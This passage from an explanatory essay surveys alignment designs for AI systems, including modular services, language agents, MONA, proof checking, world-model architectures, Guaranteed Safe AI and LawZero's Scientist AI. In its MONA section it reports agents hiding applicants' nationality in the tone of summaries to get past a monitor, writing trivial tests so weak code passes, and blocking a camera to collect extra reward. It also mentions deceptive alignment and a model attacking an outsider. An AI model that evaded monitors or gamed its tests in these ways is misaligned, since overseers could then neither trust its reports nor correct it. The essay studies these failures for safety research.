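- **Adaptivity** is whether it will work across the conditions it is likely to meet. A car should cope with rain and heavy traffic, though not with being under water. A powerful AI system can change its own conditions, so it must also not turn into a kind of system that the paradigm can't describe.
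- **Economy** is whether it will do the job within a given budget of data, computing power and money.
- **Control** is whether it has settings that people can rely on, so that whenever they choose setting c, it does the corresponding job $F_c$.

Aimability combines control with the part of adaptivity that concerns keeping a goal. The alignment tax is roughly how much economy a system gives up to gain control.

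Alignment researchers who discussed CAIS in 2019 and 2020 raised objections under all three headings. On adaptivity, they worried that the services would merge into an agent, either by colluding or because one came to dominate the rest. The methods for reasoning about separate services would then no longer apply. On control, they suspected that Drexler had only moved the problem to the systems that police the services and build new ones, since trusting those systems might require aligning an agent. On economy, they thought that agents could solve valuable problems that no achievable collection of services could, or that a single integrated system would perform better with enough data and computing power.

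A reader can accept some of these objections without the others. The services might well grow into an agent, but that agent might be aligned if people had already made each part safe. Or the policing service might have to be an aligned agent even though the collection as a whole never became an agent.

So far the objection about economy has held up best. In the leading AI products of 2026, the same general-purpose network translates, writes software and plans. A company can still give such a network one narrow task at a time, but the network keeps all its other abilities, so the boundary is looser than the one Drexler had in mind.

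### Conjecture's attempt to sell a modular system

The London company Conjecture, founded in 2022, tried to build a business on a modular alternative. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes AI that solves tasks by the same reasoning steps a person would use and shows those steps in language the user can read and edit. Its designers wanted to avoid four things:

- scaling models up without limit
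- autonomous agents, alone or in swarms
- large black boxes
- end-to-end training of a system's whole behaviour, because its goals would then come from a process nobody understands

Conjecture planned to build a library of small components, each for a specific task, and to use language models sparingly. For instance, an insurer might have one component extract the dates from a claim, another look up the policy and a third compare the amounts, while a clerk supervised them. Conjecture accepted that such systems would be less powerful than a superintelligence and considered this an advantage. It also expected them to replace the risk of misalignment with the risk of misuse, which is an improvement only for people who trust the systems' owners.

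By February 2024 the company had about 20 staff and its first business customers. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, wrote as its chief executive that it was "all in" on the idea. He promised components with "perfect accuracy" that would combine into longer tasks, and a system that could do ten simple jobs in order, every time. He gave no measurements. Accuracy matters a great deal here, because errors accumulate. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability

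$p^n$

A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable works only 37% of the time, and even at 99.9% it fails about one time in ten. But a modular design makes it easier to add a check after each step, which can catch many of these errors.

Later that year, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the work as a kind of software engineering. It retells a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose code is so tangled that engineers who change one line must spend days running millions of tests, then adjust obscure settings until the tests pass. Leahy and Alfour think neural networks are worse because Oracle's engineers can at least test one piece of the code by itself, while a network's developers can only test the whole network and hope that fixing one fault doesn't cause another.

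In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and he left for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Start-ups close for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about whether Conjecture's systems were easier to control. It is slightly better evidence about whether they could compete commercially. Leahy had predicted that businesses would prefer his product to "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder", but the companies selling the kind of system he was describing have done much better.

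### Christiano's case for language-model agents

In 2023 Christiano argued that language-model agents already offered many of the benefits of modularity. He meant programs like AutoGPT, which gave a language model a goal and had it plan and carry out one step after another. He considered them an unusually safe way to reach any given level of capability. The comparison is between two equally capable systems, for instance a smaller model that solves a problem in ten readable steps and a larger one that solves it at once.

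In Christiano's argument, the agent takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. If someone asks it to raise money for a charity, it writes letters to donors, because that is what people would do. Developers don't have to define success as a measurable quantity such as dollars raised, so they don't train the agent to raise money fraudulently. Christiano thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious problem of this kind appeared.

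He also expected better agent software to let developers make do with weaker models. One of his main fears was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. He thought this was less likely in a simpler model, and that most of the danger came from optimizing large black boxes end to end. When people can understand the parts of a task, they can also see more easily what a system is doing and have more places to intervene. He was more ambivalent about speeding up the development of such agents, partly because of its effect on the pace of later progress.

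The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as text. In Smallville, a simulated town from a 2023 experiment, each character had a written backstory and record of what it had seen, which a language model turned into a plan for the day. One character, Sam Moore, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes. A developer could change his goal by editing a sentence.

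Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin from an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four steps towards a catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence:

$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$

They think language agents should lower the result from about 10% to about 1%. This estimate depends heavily on the agent pursuing the goals in its file rather than following some other tendency in the network that reads the file. Claude Mythos 5 is a reason for caution, because adding facts to its written progress summary did not stop its attacks, although adding an order usually did. Editing the text therefore gives people some control, but the network can have aims that appear nowhere in the file.

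### The prediction about end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied to Christiano that the field would not keep building agents in this way. He expected developers to train them by reinforcement learning on long tasks in complicated environments, because that would be the fastest way to get working agents. He thought these agents would be about as hard to align as anything the field could build. He also doubted that splitting up tasks helped much at the time, and said he knew of no natural task where handing subproblems to separate processes beat a good prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. It was an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing its own code, and its creators had shown that it did worse when they removed parts of the surrounding software.

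Christiano made some predictions that people can now check. He expected a growing gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning or tool use. He thought agents trained end to end would still work in steps that at least looked understandable, and would use tools designed for people. He guessed end-to-end training would improve performance only marginally.

Habryka was right about the training. By January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were describing systems based on language models as increasingly trained by reinforcement learning over many steps. Developers now have engineering systems built for the purpose, and the growing share of progress that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to training after pretraining suggests that the effect has not been marginal. Christiano was right about how agents would look from outside,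 since they still reason in sentences, call tools and observe the results. (Whether those sentences reveal the real reasoning is a separate dispute.)

This weakens his safety argument. He may still be right that readable steps make a system safer than an equally capable one without them. But his reason was that nobody was training agents to produce measurable results, and developers now do so routinely. Current models also exploit flaws in the scoring used to train them, which is the problem he hoped to postpone.

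### Supervising the process

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning can still choose what to reward. Outcome-based training rewards the result, for example whether a program passes its tests, while process supervision rewards each step according to how good it looks to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system. In Christiano's strict version of process supervision, the reward for an action must not depend on what happens when the agent carries it out. He wanted to improve a model's answers with written reasoning and smaller subtasks, then use process-based rewards to train a model to give the improved answers directly. He considered this about as safe as training a model to imitate people, and more likely to keep up with rival methods.

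Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured what such a choice changes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in the current situation $s_i$ that maximizes the present reward plus the expected later ones:

$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$

Here T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The first action can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off later. The researchers' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), drops the sum and maximizes only

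$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose point the overseer can see.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality 100% of the time and the sign of their cash flow only 70%. They trained the model five times with each method, using the same rewards.

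Both methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by that measure neither agent appeared to be misbehaving. But the agent with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

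In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for writing correct tests, however easy, and up to 1 point for passing them. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on the researchers' own hidden tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

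The researchers also used a small simulated grid, where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step it took. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box, which raised its score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but those trained with MONA did not.

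These were small tests, and the ones with language models had only two steps. The researchers also had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good to learn much. In one loan run they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still hid it. The monitor therefore probably didn't teach the model to hide it. The main comparison still holds, because the two methods differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier steps.

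MONA can make a system perform worse when the measured result is exactly what people want. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Under MONA, an overseer who shared their first opinion would have trained the program not to play it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers instead of computing them. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

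### A research assistant built in two ways

An assistant that answers doctors' questions about medicines could be built from three networks. A planner divides each question into written requests, a searcher finds passages in medical journals, the planner drafts an answer, and a checker marks any sentence that the passages don't support. Engineers use experts' judgements to train each network for its own job. They train the planner on judgements of its requests and drafts, the searcher on judgements of how relevant its passages are, and the checker on judgements of which sentences lack support.

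Suppose a doctor asks whether a blood-pressure drug is safe in pregnancy, and the answer leaves out a danger in the last three months. An engineer reads the planner's requests, sees that they covered only the first three months, and corrects the planner. If the hospital later decides to exclude studies paid for by drug companies, someone can add a line to the searcher's instructions and test it on a hundred requests, without changing the planner or the checker.

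Now suppose the engineers train all three networks together to raise the ratings that doctors give the final answers. With $\theta_P$, $\theta_S$ and $\theta_C$ for the weights of the planner, searcher and checker, they have replaced three separate goals with one:

$\min_{\theta_P} L_P,\quad \min_{\theta_S} L_S,\quad \min_{\theta_C} L_C \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \min_{\theta_P,\,\theta_S,\,\theta_C} L_{\text{ratings}}$

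The answers may get better for good reasons. For instance, the planner can learn to avoid requests that the searcher handles badly. But training now rewards relevant passages and careful checks only as far as they improve the ratings. If doctors like confident answers, the planner might learn to ask for "current evidence" because that makes the searcher return reassuring studies, and the checker might learn to let confident sentences through.

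The messages would still be in ordinary English, so an engineer who read them might notice nothing. Testing the searcher separately could also miss the problem, because the searcher would return biased results only when a request used the planner's wording. Redirecting the assistant would be harder too. The new line about company-funded studies would compete with habits that had earned high ratings. A better searcher might make the answers worse, because it wouldn't respond to the planner's cues. After any change, the engineers would have to test the whole system again.

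Leaving the checker out of the joint training would help less than it seems, because a planner rewarded for getting past a fixed checker can learn the checker's blind spots. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loans. They had a model with fixed weights make the decision and rewarded the summaries for how that decision turned out, and the agent soon learned to sway the model through the tone of the summaries. The engineers would do better to have experts judge each set of requests and passages without seeing the final ratings, though this takes a lot of expert time and discards any good tactic that the experts don't understand.

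They can also borrow the nationality test by changing only the name of the drug's manufacturer and seeing whether the answer changes. This works on either version of the assistant. In the version with separately trained parts, they could then give each network both names and find the one whose output changes. In the jointly trained version, the bias might depend on how the networks interact, so that no single network shows it when tested alone.

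## Neurosymbolic systems and systems with explicit world models

In the doctors' research assistant, joint training could change how the networks used a phrase like "current evidence" without changing its wording. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs, whose meaning stays the same during training. If a hospital writes a rule that caps a drug at 40 milligrams a day, the rule still means 40 milligrams after the networks are trained further. Some researchers also separate the part of a system that predicts what will happen from the part that holds its goals, so that people can set the goals directly.

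### Control and checking

Engineers combine networks and symbols in several ways:

- A network can turn raw data into symbols for rules to use. For example, it reads a scanned prescription, and hand-written rules decide whether two of the drugs conflict.
- A symbolic search can call on networks for guesses. AlphaGo searched through sequences of moves and used networks to suggest moves and judge positions.
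- A network can call a symbolic tool, as when a language model writes a short program to do a long calculation.
- Developers can add a penalty to the training loss whenever a network breaks a rule. Nothing symbolic remains once training ends, so the network may still break the rule on unfamiliar inputs.
- A network can propose an output for a symbolic program to accept or reject.

For aimability, it matters a great deal whether the symbolic part controls the system or only checks its output. In a controlled system, people write a scoring function U, and the system looks for the output a that scores highest:

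$a^* = \arg\max_a U(a)$

In a checked system, people write a test C, and the network may produce anything in the set

$\{a : C(a) = \text{true}\}$

Changing U changes what the system pursues, as when someone flips the sign of a chess engine's evaluation function, but changing C only changes what the system can't do. The more the acceptable outputs differ, the more depends on the network's choice among them. A cap of 40 milligrams still permits every lower dose, including doses too small to help anyone, so the hospital has to trust the network to choose well.

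### Proofs that a machine can check

Checking works unusually well in mathematics because any valid proof establishes the theorem, so it hardly matters which one the network produces. Lean is a programming language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A person or a model first translates a conjecture into Lean, and then a neural network writes a candidate proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed, and the network tries again.

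The network can be quite unreliable without making the result unreliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one valid proof in n attempts is

$1 - (1-p)^n$

A network that is right only 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of finding a proof within 300 attempts. Its mistakes use up computing power but don't produce false theorems.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Proof checkers catch this kind of mistake. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers.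 The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Mathematicians could therefore accept a surprising result without trusting the model that found it.

Checkers are useful in training too. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof kernel is much harder for an AI system to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. In the MONA experiments, a model that wrote its own tests learned to write trivial ones. A model couldn't weaken Lean's kernel that way, but if developers let it write the statement to be proved, it could still choose an easy one.

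Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, assuming the axioms and kernel are sound, but the statement may not capture what people wanted. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that sorts patients by urgency, with a proof that each patient on the output list is at least as urgent as the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification but omits every patient. The specification also needed to require that the output contain the same patients as the input.

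A proof also doesn't reveal what goal the network was pursuing. A system with a harmful aim could submit valid proofs for years, because Lean checks only the proofs it receives. If Claude Mythos 5 had been proving theorems with internet access, checking its final proof would not have stopped it from attacking an outsider along the way.

Most tasks have no checker like Lean anyway. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) considers a system in which a network proposes sentences, and finds no known program that could check a new sentence as conclusively as a proof checker checks a proof. Such a program would need a full grammar and a theory of meaning. A hospital can use a program to check the spelling in a letter to a grieving family, but has none that can check whether the letter is kind.

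### Marcus's case for symbols and Cheng's case against

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on deep learning alone, thinks reliable AI needs symbols. A rule with variables, such as x + y, applies to any pair of numbers, while a network that learned addition from examples may fail on numbers unlike those in its training data. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that the leading AI companies have already started using symbols. Their models do better on hard problems when they can write code and run it in an interpreter, which is a symbolic program.

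This is decent evidence that symbols make systems more capable, and the agents of 2026 rely heavily on such tools. It is much weaker evidence about aimability, because the language model still determines what code to run and how to use the answer. More accurate calculation doesn't prevent a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

Cheng (2026) makes nearly the opposite argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If people could describe everything a language model does in readable rules, those rules would amount to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human experts. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models valuable are the ones rules can't capture. He illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text. Ding's best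 cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he is using, and each of these depends on the others.

Cheng's proof doesn't quite work. The expert systems people built were weaker than language models, but they contained only as many rules as experts could write by hand, and a far larger set might do better. A neural network is itself a program of explicit arithmetic, though it is far too long to read. Cheng's conclusion is more plausible if it is limited to rules short enough for people to understand. It would then be a serious problem for symbolic control, since nobody could write a scoring function for good medical advice.

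It is less of a problem for checking. Cheng himself recommends permission controls and other outside limits because they don't depend on what happens inside the model. For example, a bank can block any payment above £10,000 without knowing why the model tried to make it.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed an architecture that keeps learned knowledge apart from goals in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts how each possible action would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, with low scores for good ones, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. The design also has a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task. With $s_t$ for the state at time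 t, $a_t$ for the action and F for the world model, the actor solves

$\min_{a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$

The objective is in C, which has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and training never changes. LeCun compares it to pain and hunger in animals. The second is a critic that learns to predict intrinsic costs further in the future. Designers could in principle give the system a new objective while keeping everything it has learned about the world, so it comes close to having Soares's goal slot.

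LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built part of this and described it in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a world model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. A person sets a goal by giving the system a picture of the result they want. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of actions, picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture in the network's internal description, takes a step and plans again. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

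People could change the robot's goal by changing the picture, with no further training. But the range of goals was narrow, because a picture can show a result such as a cup on a shelf but not a rule such as stopping if a child walks in.

LeCun has since left Meta and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models.

In a 2023 reply to LeCun's proposal, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it has "an unsolved technical alignment problem". The design has a place for the objective, but LeCun doesn't explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a powerful machine treat people well, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how. A cost that falls whenever people smile would have the same problem as Hibbard's proposal. As with the diamond maximizer, designers would also have to find "person" or "harm" among concepts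 that the world model learned on its own. The critic could also learn the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent did.

LeCun has answered in talks and public debates that designers can add guardrails as further costs and improve them through testing, much as engineers gradually made jet engines reliable. A language model may fail to follow an instruction, but a planner that chooses only by cost has to take every guardrail into account. This argument is persuasive for a robot arm, where an engineer can write a cost for pressing too hard and test whether it works. But LeCun's design could make an objective easier to install without making a good one much easier to write. For a system that could manipulate its users, the engineer would need a way to measure manipulation, and testing would help only if people noticed the failures in time to correct them.

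### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a checked proof to actions in the physical world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance by limiting how much an action may raise the probability of some harm compared with doing nothing. A verifier then produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People set the limits in the specification but give the system its task separately, so the framework is mainly a way to check that the system stays within those limits.

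An infusion pump controlled by an AI system makes a simple example. Suppose a patient's body keeps 80% of a drug from one hour to the next, the pump can add at most 1 unit an hour, and concentrations above 8 are dangerous. If $x_t$ is the concentration after t hours, then

$x_{t+1} \le 0.8\,x_t + 1$

A patient who starts at 5 or below can never go above 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. This argument is a certificate that covers every sequence of doses the AI system could choose, for as long as the pump runs, so the hospital doesn't need to know how the system chooses them.

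Certificates for a power grid or a large program are far harder to find. But programme director Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that checking a certificate can be much easier than finding it. Developers can therefore leave the search to a neural network and trust only a small checker, as mathematicians do with Lean.

The usual objection is that the world model may be wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model things like the human body accurately enough for strong guarantees. Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and the body keeps 90% of the drug each hour instead of the 80% in the model. At full dose the concentration climbs towards 10 (since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10), which poisons the patient even though the proof is still valid.

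Supporters reply that the model can cover a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess. If it allows for patients who keep anything up to 90%, the pump may add at most 0.8 units an hour, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 = 8. The patient with failing kidneys is then safe. However, a patient who keeps 80% may need 5 units, and the pump can't hold them above 4, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 = 4. So caution about the model also has an alignment tax. Ammann also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model and raise an alarm when they don't fit, which could catch the failing kidneys after a few blood tests.

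This reply works well for pumps but is weak for, say, an AI system that writes political speeches, because nobody has equations for how a speech affects an election. A range wide enough to be safe would probably rule out every speech.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed before Ammann. ARIA originally wanted to show AI systems doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that would require such a guarantee before allowing any action. In November 2025, ARIA announced it had dropped its plan to pay a team to develop the machine learning for this. Dalrymple had come to expect that the leading companies' models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

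In May 2026 Ammann reported that £18 million had moved from that work to tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is now building open-source software for writing formal models, storing claims with their proofs, and helping people examine specifications. It is focusing first on cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall with a proof of correctness. The programme ends in late 2027.

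Safeguarded AI thus competes less with the dominant paradigm than it once did. Ordinary language models would write the programs and proofs, and the guarantee would come from the software around them, which is the easiest of the four levels to change. People would still have to check the specifications and assumptions, which is harder to automate. Ammann expects trust to depend on these as AI systems produce more proofs, and a person has to notice if one of them permits an empty list of patients.

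### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed building an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal that June to develop this "Scientist AI". In its research overview, LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). It plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

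The central part is the Predictor, which takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Language models instead compute probabilities for which words come next, so they can learn to repeat false claims that people often make.

LawZero wants to avoid this by relabelling the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone made a claim, along with who, where and when, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. A message like "don't let them switch me off" would then be evidence about whoever wrote it, and training wouldn't reward the Predictor for writing similar messages. With $D_n$ for the relabelled data and $P_0$ for the probabilities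 before seeing any data, the Predictor Q should approximate

$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$

for a statement y in a context x. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that could account for the evidence, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and can combine those judgements into its answer.

Goals enter only through ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, which people can read. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference is at least a threshold α:

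$\text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{logit}\, p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that figure. If the chance of harm without that knowledge were 1%, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.7, and a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would withhold the prediction.

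#### Keeping the Predictor disinterested

A system optimized only for accuracy could still be dangerous if it makes its own predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match. The remedy is "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in training may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause once people use them. The Predictor can forecast those effects when asked, but training never rewards it for bringing them about.

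Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. Let b(z) be how strongly the forecast leans towards "up" when the number is at z. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$b(-z) = -b(z)$

so any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It can't steer the number to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the number to 0, because a rule that always pushes towards 0 has the required symmetry. The condition also applies strictly only to the training process, and a particular Predictor might violate it by accident.

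The paper's main theorem is about such accidents. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the chance of harm by more than a level that people have fixed. Bengio and colleagues compare Predictors with the same training loss. If R is the largest share of dangerous ones among randomly initialized Predictors at any level of loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, then

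$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a large harm requires many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be

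$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$

The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this calculation does, and that assumption is questionable. The CoinRun agent's failures all came from one wrong rule, "go right". Similarly, a Predictor that had learned that friendly messages are harmless could misjudge all 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues answer that broad errors raise the training loss, so training should remove them. That seems right for an error that affects most questions, but less so for one confined to a kind of harm that the data barely covers.

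#### Honesty about what the system believes

A further objection is that training for true answers may not produce honest ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that matches what the system considers most likely. Developers of an opaque system can't see its beliefs, so they can only reward answers that are true. A system trained this way may answer dishonestly in situations unlike its training.

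Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements, and the final answer depends on the probabilities the Predictor assigns to them. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a misleading explanation would be hard to sustain. They admit this is only a partial solution, because the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

Some ordinary language models turn out to be fairly consistent without any such training. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for probabilities that ought to satisfy

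$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(X \mid z)$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to its report being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each number separately, so that a model couldn't adjust one to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 1.5 percentage points of the answers implied by its other numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5's were within 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent, and rewording the questions didn't fix this. Within each model's answers, the less consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

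A company that wants consistent forecasts may not need a new architecture. But the main reason to build the Predictor is to avoid harmful goals, and a system that gives consistent probabilities can still have them.

#### What LawZero has built

LawZero's results so far are mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues describe what the relabelling of data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Their safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The only experiment in the papers LawZero lists tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, and the models could easily identify which one. The researchers suspect that a model might use similar clues to recognise when it is in training.

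LawZero now has money to try its ideas at a larger scale. It began with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), and in September it announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Like ARIA's tools, the new design would first be used to check conventional systems. It would serve as a guardrail that estimates how dangerous the next action of another company's AI agent is and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

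### Do the safeguards fail together?

A guardrail adds most protection when it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the other safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability

$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$

If they always fail on the same occasions, the probability is still 10%, and nine of the methods add nothing.

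Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to alignment against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the approaches build directly on the standard way of training language models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These three shared nearly all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing a good one.

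They concluded that Scientist AI avoids both of these problems. They also saw no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The design also wouldn't depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Its main weakness was the alignment tax, because they expected it to be substantially less capable than standard models for the foreseeable future. They also worried that agency might emerge in a capable enough system, and that even a system without goals could manipulate people or be misused. They left open whether Scientist AI might collude with an agent it was guarding.

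In theory, Scientist AI and iterated amplification had the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification is Christiano's method of having people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Dung and Mai considered Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on people annotating data and has no obvious limit on performance. They doubted that private companies would accept its alignment tax and suggested public funding. The funding from Canada and Germany roughly matches that suggestion.

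Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They assess Scientist AI as a proposal, while the methods they rate less favourably have been used for years. Several of the design's advantages depend on the assumption that it has no agency. Dung and Mai think it avoids faking good behaviour because faking requires agency, and that it needn't generalize from alignment training because it has no agency to align. If the Predictor turned out to have goals, it would lose both protections.

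Even an imperfect Scientist AI guardrail could be valuable if it made different mistakes from a company's existing monitor. If each missed one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. Their mistakes would probably be more closely related if LawZero built its Predictor from a pretrained language model instead of training it from scratch.

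## Readable reasoning against latent reasoning

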